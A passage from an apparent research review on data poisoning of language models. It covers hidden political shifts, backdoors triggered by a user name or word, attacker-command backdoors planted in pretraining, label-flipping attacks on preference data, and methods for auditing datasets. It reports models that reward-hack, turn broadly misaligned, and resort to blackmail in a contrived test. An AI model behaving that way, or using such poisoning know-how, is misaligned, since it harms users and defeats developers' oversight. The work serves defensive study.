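Many companies fine-tune models on data about their own field, whereas few developers would train on Hitler's biography by accident. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested such data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in a dry academic style, once from a free-market point of view and once from the left. They read the answers to check that each was factually defensible and kept to economics. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

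GPT-4.1 trained on either version shifted in the same political direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. The table shows the average shift outside the training subject, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative values mean a shift to the right.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, free-market | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
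| Business and finance advice, free-market | 62 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The last three datasets resemble what a company might use. The workplace answers, for instance, treated individual complaints as signs of structural problems and focused on the affected employee's point of view. Each answer is ordinary advice from a human-resources consultant, but training on fifty of them moved the model almost as far left as training on 200 left-leaning economics lessons.

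Counting the left-leaning and right-leaning answers would have exposed both these datasets and the tilted cover letters. But Graham and colleagues also trained a model on balanced economics answers, and it ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Language models tend to lean left, so answers balanced by some outside standard can still move a model to the right. To predict that shift, a reviewer would have to know the model's original political leaning.

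Accurate data also made models less safe. One dataset promoted food supplements. Research supported every claim and every dose was within the studied range, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product and ended by urging the user to buy it. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back against dangerous delusions, and the model trained on supplement marketing scored 0.59. A model trained on accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine scored 0.58. The wellness-style model's answers also became more credulous on control questions, by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its lower score may partly reflect the judge's reaction to its tone.

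On a poster about the work, Graham and colleagues report that one model gave an extreme political answer to a very benign prompt 28% of the time. The average change was smaller on a test that used public opinion questions and no LLM judge. The partisan score on that test was 0.05 before training, 0.01 after free-market training and 0.07 after left-leaning training.

It isn't clear that the models acquired a political outlook. Those trained on free-market economics also became more likely to turn right at a fork and to stir clockwise. Their choice between east and west did not change, and the researchers suspect a shallow association between words. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, at −0.04 and +0.09. The researchers tested only topics they had thought of themselves, so they could have missed other changes.

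### Bad data that needs good data to work

Each dataset discussed so far had an effect by itself, so a developer could discover that effect by training a model on the dataset and testing it. Clarke and colleagues found cases where this method would fail. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German, whether or not a prompt mentioned Michael.

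Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. Training for as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so longer training was not the cause. Even training on 100,000 lists from the German-speaking model, with none from the original model, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

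The same happened with a harmful trait. The bad examples came from a set of small tasks in which the assistant games the criterion for success, which is called reward hacking. As a form of inoculation prompting, the model's system prompt in each example included an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

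| Training data (970 examples) | With the grading prompt | With the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% reward hacking | 6.7% | Close to the untrained model |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

With the grading prompt, the untrained model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time. Replacing four fifths of the bad examples with good ones therefore more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. Clarke and colleagues measured each run at its worst point, which probably raises all the trained models' rates somewhat.

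The clean examples have to resemble the bad ones. When the researchers used general instructions instead of similar tasks, the rate was 9.7%, and with mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with reward hacking alone. An image experiment tested the effect of resemblance while keeping the number of added examples the same. A small network learned from 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled 7. It then classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

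### Two features and a penalty

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned list has two features that could account for the German-speaking source. One is the task of continuing numbers, and the other is the name Michael. Let t be the part of the trait that training attributes to the task and m the part it attributes to the name. On a poisoned example, t + m should equal 1. On a clean example, which has the task but not the name, t should be 0. Training also resists changing the model, which the regression represents as a penalty on each part. The fit minimises

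n_p(1 − t − m)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·m².

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The number q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The penalties a and c behave like extra examples without the trait. The model represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller adjustment, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

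At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)t = c·m. Without clean data this becomes 50t = 1,500m, so the task gets 30 times as much of the credit as the name. An ordinary conversation may mention Michael but doesn't ask for a list of numbers, so only m affects the model's answers there. Solving for it gives

m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The next table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and clean ones of exactly the same kind (q = 1).

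| Clean examples | Credit to the task (t) | Credit to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The clean examples contain nothing bad, but they show that the task can occur without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation for the trait. If they resemble the poisoned examples only slightly (q = 0.1), it takes ten times as many to get the same result, and completely unrelated data leave m at 0.03. The number of poisoned examples also matters, because with only 100 of them, m cannot rise above about 0.06 however much clean data the developer adds.

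Measurements of the model's internal activity fit this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far, and in what direction, an instruction to speak German shifts that activity. Training only on poisoned lists shifted it about 14% of that distance on prompts with Michael's name and 7% on prompts with other names. Training on the mixture shifted it 82% of the distance on prompts with Michael's name and very little on prompts with other names.

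The regression leaves several results unexplained. It implies that poisoned lists alone should never work, but 50,000 of them were enough to teach a Gemma model to answer Michael in German. It also doesn't account for the training method, although the German experiment failed entirely with plain gradient descent. With q = 1 and a fixed total, it predicts the strongest effect at half poisoned and half clean, but the measured peak for German was at 30% poisoned. The researchers call the regression a simplified hypothesis.

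### Effects that don't add up

The earlier account of hidden traits added up each example's slight alignment with a trait. That doesn't explain the German experiment, where neither the poisoned lists nor the clean ones had a visible effect alone, but together they changed most of the answers to one user. A review that scored each example for harm and added up the scores would have produced a total of zero.

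Statisticians have studied this problem as group influence. The influence function from robust statistics can estimate, without retraining, how removing one example would change a model. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on simple classifiers by removing groups and retraining. They built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Ranking the groups by these sums closely matched their true ranking, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the size of each group's effect.

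Repetition can cause such underestimates. Suppose a model learns something from n copies of an example with a strength of n/(n + 10). With 100 copies the strength is 0.91, and removing one copy lowers it by only 0.0008. Adding up the effects of removing each copy alone gives 0.08, but removing all the copies together lowers the strength by 0.91. Someone who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. Koh and colleagues found high correlations in the datasets they tested, which is good news for anyone who ranks data by influence, but they also constructed cases where the usual pattern fails, so it is not a general law.

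Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group:

group effect ≈ sum of single effects + ½ × sum of pair effects.

A group of 1,000 examples has 1,000 single effects but about 500,000 different pairs, so the pair effects can outweigh the sum of the single effects even if each one is tiny. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects if they share a label, and more if their labels differ. The second result resembles what Clarke and colleagues found, because their clean and poisoned examples had nearly the same prompts but came from models that behaved differently. However, Heo and colleagues' formula is an approximation for modest changes, and nobody appears to have used it to predict this kind of backdoor.

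Interactions also appear when language models learn facts. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared ways of predicting the results of fine-tuning on associations between facts. A method that allows examples to affect one another's usefulness predicted the results better than methods that give each example a fixed contribution. An example's contribution can also depend on chance. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) made models prefer a particular animal by leaving selected random numbers out of training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same model with a different random seed or order of data. Their note is preliminary, but if they are right, a reviewer can't label a number as favouring a particular animal, because its effect may change from one run to the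 next.

Adding more bad data can also reduce harm on a particular question. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, then tested the models with a system prompt that asked for answers as code. Averaged over all questions, harm rose with the share of insecure code. But when they offered the models one wish, harmful answers peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. They trained six models at each of three proportions, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be noise.

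### Small models and constructed datasets

Researchers built these datasets to produce striking results, often in small models, so the findings may not carry over to a developer's training data. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge such limits in their own work, which used language models with four and eight billion parameters and tested neither pretraining nor full fine-tuning of larger models. A developer's dataset also mixes thousands of topics, and adding clean data often weakens the effect of bad data. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the untrained model's level. When the bad examples carried a trigger, however, the clean data removed the harm from prompts without the trigger, but on prompts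 with it the harm stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The reply rebuts any claim about how often this happens. We can't use the case of a user called Michael to estimate how many commercial datasets contain a hidden backdoor, and we can't assume that the increase from 7% to 16% would recur elsewhere. The reply is also a fair objection to applying the political results to a developer with millions of examples. When Graham and colleagues mixed their left-leaning economics data with an equal amount of general data, about half of the shift remained. With the free-market data, a reliable shift remained in only two of ten subjects.

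That argument is less convincing for companies that adapt a finished model to their own needs. They often train on a few hundred examples about one subject, and Graham and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4.1, a commercial model, through the service that customers use. A larger model isn't necessarily safer either, since emergent misalignment was most consistent in the largest open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

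The dilution experiments also show that a developer can't assume data that did no harm when tested separately will do none in a mixture. The conditions for this effect could easily arise by accident. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, that model's subject area could serve as the trigger, and the other models' outputs would supply the contrast.

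Research outside such experiments has firmly established that data from different sources interact. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared published language models trained on different mixtures of text. Adding computer code improved mathematical reasoning, for example, while some other combinations made models worse. Hamidieh and colleagues then trained new models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. These results concern abilities, and values may not behave the same way.

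There is also some evidence about values from a production model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal report from Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why removing suspicious fine-tuning examples so often fails to remove a behaviour. They studied Gemini's confusion about the date and its use of blackmail in a highly contrived test. For both behaviours, they found that having a different model answer small sets of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. Gemini could apparently still learn the behaviour from the remaining data, and the replacement answers seem to have counteracted it. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples are responsible.

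## How many altered examples does it take?

Someone who tampers with training data usually controls only a small part of it. Researchers have measured how small that part can be and still affect the model, mostly with backdoors, because it is easy to count how often a trigger works. In some experiments ten altered examples had a clear effect, while in others researchers had to alter 5% of the data.

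### Pretraining

Pretraining uses so much text that even a small percentage of it is a great many documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain percentage of the documents or a certain number. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

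The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This twentyfold drop in the share made little difference. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

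Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a harder attack. Their backdoor had to make models that carry out tasks on a computer run an attacker's command, and it had to survive the usual post-training on clean data. When they altered 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion.

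In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the model issues the command at least once in 32 tries. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed model will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single try, the rates were 50.9%, 10.9% and 0.7%.

With a rarer trigger and the largest model, 1.8% of prompts set off the command in a single try, and 10.5% did so at least once in 32 tries. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, roughly 40% would have set off the command at least once in 32 tries. The successes must therefore have come repeatedly from a small group of prompts.

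Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of altered text with the rare trigger, training one model for each amount. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, 1.4% of prompts produced the command in 32 tries. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment did. A similar amount of altered text made one backdoor reliable and another barely detectable, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every behaviour.

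### Fine-tuning and preference data

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. After training on 50 to 90 altered examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. On the curve they fitted, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about a sixth more altered examples to reach 80% success. The learning rate mattered much more. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

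Even fewer examples can be enough for a simple habit. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten altered examples to make 12 models insert a particular detail into their answers, such as a name, year or place. The average success rate was 26.0% or 57.7%, depending on the design. In another version, ten examples containing seven different years led models to produce 39 different years on average, so the models had learned to add years in general.

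Rando and Tramèr (2023) found a much higher threshold in earlier work on preference data, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They altered comparisons in HH-RLHF to favor the more harmful answer whenever a trigger was present. Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 75% to 44%. But the chat model trained with the reward model's scores generally remained safe until about 5% of comparisons, or some 2,100, were altered. In reinforcement learning the attacker does not choose the answers, so the model must write a harmful answer before a high score can reinforce it.

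In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models trained with DPO. They altered 3% of the comparisons to make the models mention a certain company or political topic after an everyday sentence. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

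Fu and colleagues also varied the altered share from 0.01% to 5%, and concluded that even a minimal amount can have a substantial effect. Their own fitted curves suggest otherwise. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and the target "Tesla", the curve is

log f = 143r − 7.4,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the altered share of the data. This gives 0.06% of answers with no altered data, 0.07% when r is 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, about 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Almost all of the effect comes from the last few percentage points.

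The damage can also be limited to one kind of judgement. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels, chosen to weaken a reward model's judgement of safety. At some of these levels, the model judged ordinary chat about as well as before, so a general quality test could have missed the change.

### Broad dispositions

Behaviours without a trigger seem to need a larger share of altered examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, but when the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect of mixing insecure code with other data varied between test questions.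 On some, harmful answers appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a threshold.

Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which a trait without a trigger almost stopped spreading when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. This suggests that the share of altered data may have to be large when there is no trigger. But in their own experiments with a trigger, about 500 altered number lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to teach a model to answer one user in German.

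The table compares the main results for behaviours with a trigger.

| Study | Stage and model size (parameters) | Altered examples | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 documents (0.0035% to 0.00016%) | Gibberish after a trigger | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | 92.7% in 32 tries, 50.9% in one |
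| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 4 billion | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | The same, with a rarer trigger | 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 (9% to 0.05%) | German after a trigger | Over 80% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 8 billion | About 500 (0.5%) | German for one user | Behaviour appeared |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 8 billion | 600 (2.9%) | 19th-century persona for one user | 71.9% |
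| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, 7 and 13 billion | 212 (0.5%) | Preferring harmful answers after a trigger | Accuracy fell from about 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Full RLHF, 7 and 13 billion | About 2,100 (5%) | Harmful answers after a trigger | Worked |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO, 0.5 to 32 billion | 3% of comparisons | Mentioning a chosen name or topic after a trigger | Rise of 0.7 to 82 points |

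### Why count matters in some studies and share in others

Clean examples can limit a behaviour only if they train the model to do something that conflicts with it. When the altered examples contain a rare trigger, clean examples almost never pair that trigger with a different response. In a simple mathematical model where training resists change as strongly as 50 opposing examples would, k altered examples give the behaviour a strength of k/(k + 50) after the trigger. With 250 altered examples this is 83%, whether the dataset also has ten thousand clean examples or ten million.

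When the altered examples have no trigger, the clean examples show the opposite behaviour in the same situations. With n clean examples, the strength is k/(k + 50 + n), so the same 250 altered examples produce a strength of 2.4% among ten thousand clean examples and about 0.0025% among ten million.

Clarke and colleagues' experiment with risky financial advice fits this explanation well, because clean data removed the harm on ordinary prompts but not on prompts with a trigger. Fu and colleagues' comparison of triggers partly fits it. In Llama 3, the word "please", which many clean requests also contain, raised mentions of Tesla by 7 points, while an odd word in capitals raised them by 97. But an emoticon, presumably much rarer than "please", raised them by only 5, so rarity alone doesn't make a trigger effective.

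Souly and colleagues also tested data that directly opposed a backdoor. They took GPT-3.5 models that had learned to answer in German after the trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, although more than 9,800 ordinary examples in the original dataset had not prevented the backdoor. The opposing examples may have worked partly because they came last. Harmless examples that came after the altered ones removed a backdoor from a Llama model, but it took about 100,000 of them.

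Rando and Tramèr's results are harder to explain because their trigger was rare, yet they concluded that the share of altered examples mattered more than the number. Two passes through data with 3% altered comparisons produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the two passes included more altered prompts in total. This evidence is limited because the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and they did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of altered comparisons fixed. The need for a larger share may also come from the reinforcement learning stage, since 212 altered comparisons were enough to corrupt the reward model.

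The two studies' clean data also differed. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama to comply with harmful requests, for every altered example they included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The clean data they increased a hundredfold covered harmless requests. Rando and Tramèr's clean comparisons all came from data about harmlessness, so those comparisons may have counteracted the backdoor more strongly.

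Clean data doesn't always weaken a broad disposition much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to harmful advice about finance, medicine or sport reduced misalignment only slightly. That may be because the chats seldom contradicted the advice. But in Clarke and colleagues' work, general examples removed the financial advice's effect on answers to ordinary prompts, so the amount of clean data probably matters as well as its subject.

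The number of altered examples also can't fully predict the result on its own. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of altered examples could work in a large dataset and fail in a small one, because the small one contained too few of them. At very low shares, however, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one altered example. This batch limit can't apply to every kind of training, because Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on only about one altered document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch, and still learned its backdoor.

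The flattery in the cover letters doesn't depend on a trigger, so every label that favours a plain answer counteracts it. The share of altered labels should therefore matter, but only among comparisons where one answer is more flattering than the other. Suppose a trait distinguishes the two answers in 1% of a dataset of 260,000 comparisons, about the size of Olmo 3's. If honest labellers are evenly divided, reversing 52 of those 2,600 labels to favour the trait creates a 52/48 split. Those 52 labels are 2% of the relevant labels but only 0.02% of the dataset.

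### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

Theorists have calculated how many labels an attacker must reverse to produce a particular change. This is different from finding the breakdown point, where the damage has no limit. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change labels but not prompts or answers. In the simplest case, the reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features.

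The labels affect what such a model learns only through one total per feature. Each comparison adds to that total the difference between its two answers on the feature, multiplied by the probability that the first answer wins. If two sets of labels give the same totals, the model learns the same scores from both.

Let δ be the list of changes that an attack makes to these probabilities, and let Pδ be the part of δ that affects the totals. Kusaka and colleagues prove that any attack with the same effect must reverse at least

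(sum of the squared entries of Pδ) / (largest entry of Pδ, ignoring signs)

labels. In the cover letters the only feature is flattery, and every pair differs in it equally. Moving 10,000 comparisons from an even split to 52/48 makes every entry of Pδ equal to 0.02. The squares add up to 4, and 4/0.02 is 200. Reversing 200 labels does produce this split, so the bound is exact here.

The calculation also shows when an attacker has reversed more labels than necessary. An attacker who reversed 300 labels in favour of flattery and 100 against it would get the same result by reversing any 200 in favour. Kusaka and colleagues' method removes these unnecessary reversals from existing attacks, and it removes the most when the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. In such datasets, many sets of labels can have the same effect, so an attacker could choose comparisons where the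 two responses are almost equally good, since a reviewer is least likely to question those labels.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a related result for DPO with a similarly simple model. Reversing a label changes that comparison's pull on the model by a fixed amount, regardless of what the model has learned. If the model gives the honest choice a probability of 70%, the honest label pulls towards that choice with a strength of 0.3 and the reversed label pulls away from it with a strength of 0.7, a total change of 1. At 90%, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, so the change is still 1. The attacker therefore has to find the smallest set of reversals whose fixed changes add up to the desired change. In more complicated models, the size of each change generally depends on the current parameters.

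Large changes can require disproportionately many altered examples. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound for DPO whose main term grows roughly with the square of the distance between the starting model and the attacker's target, so doubling the distance makes that term about four times as large. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that a fixed number of flips may not reach the full target, so it also considers targets as little as 10% of the way there.

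None of these bounds gives the number of altered examples needed to distort a real language model's values. Kusaka and colleagues, for example, let the attacker adjust probabilities by any fraction, while a real dataset usually has only one or a few labels per comparison. They also assume that training finds the best possible fit.

### Which altered examples would pass review?

Many of the experiments that needed the fewest altered examples used ones that a reviewer would reject. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents broke off into random characters and words, and their fine-tuning examples answered English questions in German or complied with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr's comparisons contained an odd trigger word and marked the more harmful answer as better, and the researchers assumed that nobody checked the labels. These experiments measure how little bad data it takes to change a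 model, but they don't measure how much of that data a careful reviewer would miss.

Some of Hu and colleagues' altered documents read like ordinary technical writing. A hurried reviewer might accept them, though one who asked what the command did could find the problem. The larger difficulty is that the altered documents make up 0.1% of a pretraining set, and nobody will read all the documents in it.

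A reviewer without the relevant expertise would probably miss the errors in Wang and colleagues' subtly incorrect advice, though an expert could still reject the examples one at a time. Training on this advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect advice, so less visible mistakes aren't necessarily less harmful. Scoring may partly explain the difference, because models trained on the obvious mistakes gave absurd answers more often, and the researchers counted those as incoherent instead of misaligned.

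In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues used altered examples that looked more plausible individually. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of comparisons, favoring pairs of similar overall quality, and used the same everyday sentence as a trigger. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell much more than honesty in most of the 22 models. In the largest model, the helpfulness score fell by 56 points and the honesty score by 11. A reviewer judging overall quality might have accepted many of the swaps, but one asked specifically about helpfulness could have noticed that the less helpful answer was marked as preferred.

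Clarke and colleagues' number lists are the clearest case of altered examples that would pass review, because they look like the clean lists. Their old bird names look almost as harmless, but training on 600 of them among 20,000 current names produced a 19th-century persona for one user in 71.9% of answers. For a smaller Gemma model, the rate was 77.3% with 600 old names but only 7.7% with 100 in a dataset of the same size.

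Both experiments relied on a trigger, which the cover letters don't have. A closer test would reverse only evenly divided preference labels, leave every prompt and answer unchanged, and measure how much more the trained model flatters everyone. Experiments that have done this are hard to find.

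## What does examining the whole dataset reveal?

Counting how often the more flattering response won revealed the bias in the cover letter comparisons, because slight preferences add up over thousands of examples. But someone had to think of checking for flattery first. Newer methods also combine evidence across a dataset, and they use a language model to measure or describe what the examples have in common. A few can identify a trait that nobody thought to look for.

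### Finding the instruction behind the data

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) looks for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. Hu and colleagues, who made the sycophantic subsets of Tulu 2.5, first tried it on lists of numbers from a teacher model instructed to love a particular animal. SALVE makes such lists more probable under a student model by adjusting the student's prompt, rather than its parameters as fine-tuning does.

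In theory, no prompt can explain the lists better than the teacher's own. Let s* be the teacher's prompt and s any candidate. The loss is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the teacher's answers when its prompt is s:

loss(s) = H + KL(s*, s).

H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are, and it doesn't depend on s. KL(s*, s) is the KL divergence between the answers under the two prompts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when each answer has the same probability under both prompts. The loss is therefore lowest at s*, and under mild conditions no other prompt has an equally low loss. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, which real lists don't provide. It also doesn't show how to find s*, since nobody can try every possible text.

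SALVE searches for an approximate answer in three steps:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the words of the system prompt would go, and train only these vectors to make the data as probable as possible.
2. With the vectors in place, ask the same model to write out its system prompt. The reply is often something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. Build a better reply sentence by sentence. Sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best prompts so far, try all 64 results as the system prompt on 256 training examples, and keep the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds, report the best prompt found at any point.

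Hu and colleagues made four datasets of 10,000 lists each, using teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and ran SALVE five times on each dataset. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The model named the target animal as its favourite 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, 98% with the teachers' own prompts and 4% with no prompt.

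None of the seven other search methods produced a prompt that named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts and revised them based on their scores, which led to sensible instructions for continuing number sequences. Others produced gibberish that fitted the data surprisingly well. The best of these lowered the loss from 0.523 without a prompt to 0.452, while SALVE reached 0.437 and the teachers' prompts 0.410. A prompt can therefore achieve more than half of the loss reduction from the teachers' prompts and still be meaningless to a reader. An older method that also asks the model to put trained vectors into words produced the animal's name in 17 of 20 runs, so that step probably matters more than SALVE's search method.

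### Hidden themes in preference pairs

Preference data are a harder test because no teacher wrote the answers under a hidden instruction. From the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo 2 model to select the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to be sycophantic, and another 25,000 for an instruction to be evil. They then ran SALVE three times on each subset with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the one used for selection.

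An LLM auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training might change the model. Another LLM then scored the prompt by checking whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. As a control, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on randomly chosen pairs from the same dataset. The resulting prompts were almost always generic and scored near zero, so the earlier high scores weren't just a result of allowing five guesses.

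A developer who didn't know the answer would find the results harder to interpret. The three runs can disagree, and the prompts can contain invented details. One prompt from the sycophancy data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". The developer could check the pairs for compliments and remarks about carbs, but this check would also miss a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

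The tilt in the cover letters is also much weaker than the one in these selected pairs. In a batch of 256 comparisons, flattery would win about 133 times in the tilted dataset and 128 times in an even one, with a standard deviation of 8 in both cases. A prompt that described the 52/48 split exactly would fit better than a neutral prompt in 63% of batches from the tilted dataset, but also in 38% of batches from the even one. Scoring prompts on all 10,000 comparisons would change these figures to 98% and 2%, but would take about 40 times as much computation per prompt.

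### Predicting an effect without training

A developer who has a specific trait in mind can check for it with less compute. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a dataset's side effects before training, a task they call Data2Behavior. They run each training example through the original model, record the model's internal activity at the last token, and average the results into one vector per layer. They then add a multiple α of these vectors to the model's activity while asking it test questions, such as which animal it likes best. If the model now picks pandas more often, they predict that training on the data would have the same effect.

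The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named each target. People and LLMs had screened the training examples for any connection to the targets, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found one.

| Target | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
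| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predicted direction is right for three targets, but the prediction for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York City is entirely wrong. Training on ordinary data lowered the figure for New York City even further, to 0.8%. The biased data did favour the city compared with ordinary data, but fine-tuning itself had a much larger effect in the other direction. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data is likely to change answers to questions like "What is your favorite tree?". Both predictions about a dataset and tests of the trained model therefore have to be compared with the effect of training on ordinary data.

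Wang and colleagues report no false alarms on ordinary data, but they counted any change below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. The predicted rate also depends on α, which sets how much of the vector is added. With only four of the Reagan examples, the rate was 15.6% at α = 1 and 17.6% at α = 2. It fell to zero at α = 3 because adding too much of the vector makes the model write nonsense.

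Four examples were enough to predict the direction, but every example in that dataset carried the bias. If only one in twenty did, the average would contain a twentieth of the signal, and multiplying the vector by twenty to compensate would turn the answers into nonsense. If the developer had a clean dataset, subtracting its average might isolate the signal. Wang and colleagues leave mixed data for later work. In their tests, a prediction took 10% to 27% as much computing time as fine-tuning.

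### Scoring each example for a named trait

An average over the dataset doesn't tell a developer which examples to remove. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides a score for single examples. A persona vector, v, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. The score of a training example with prompt x and answer y is

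v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

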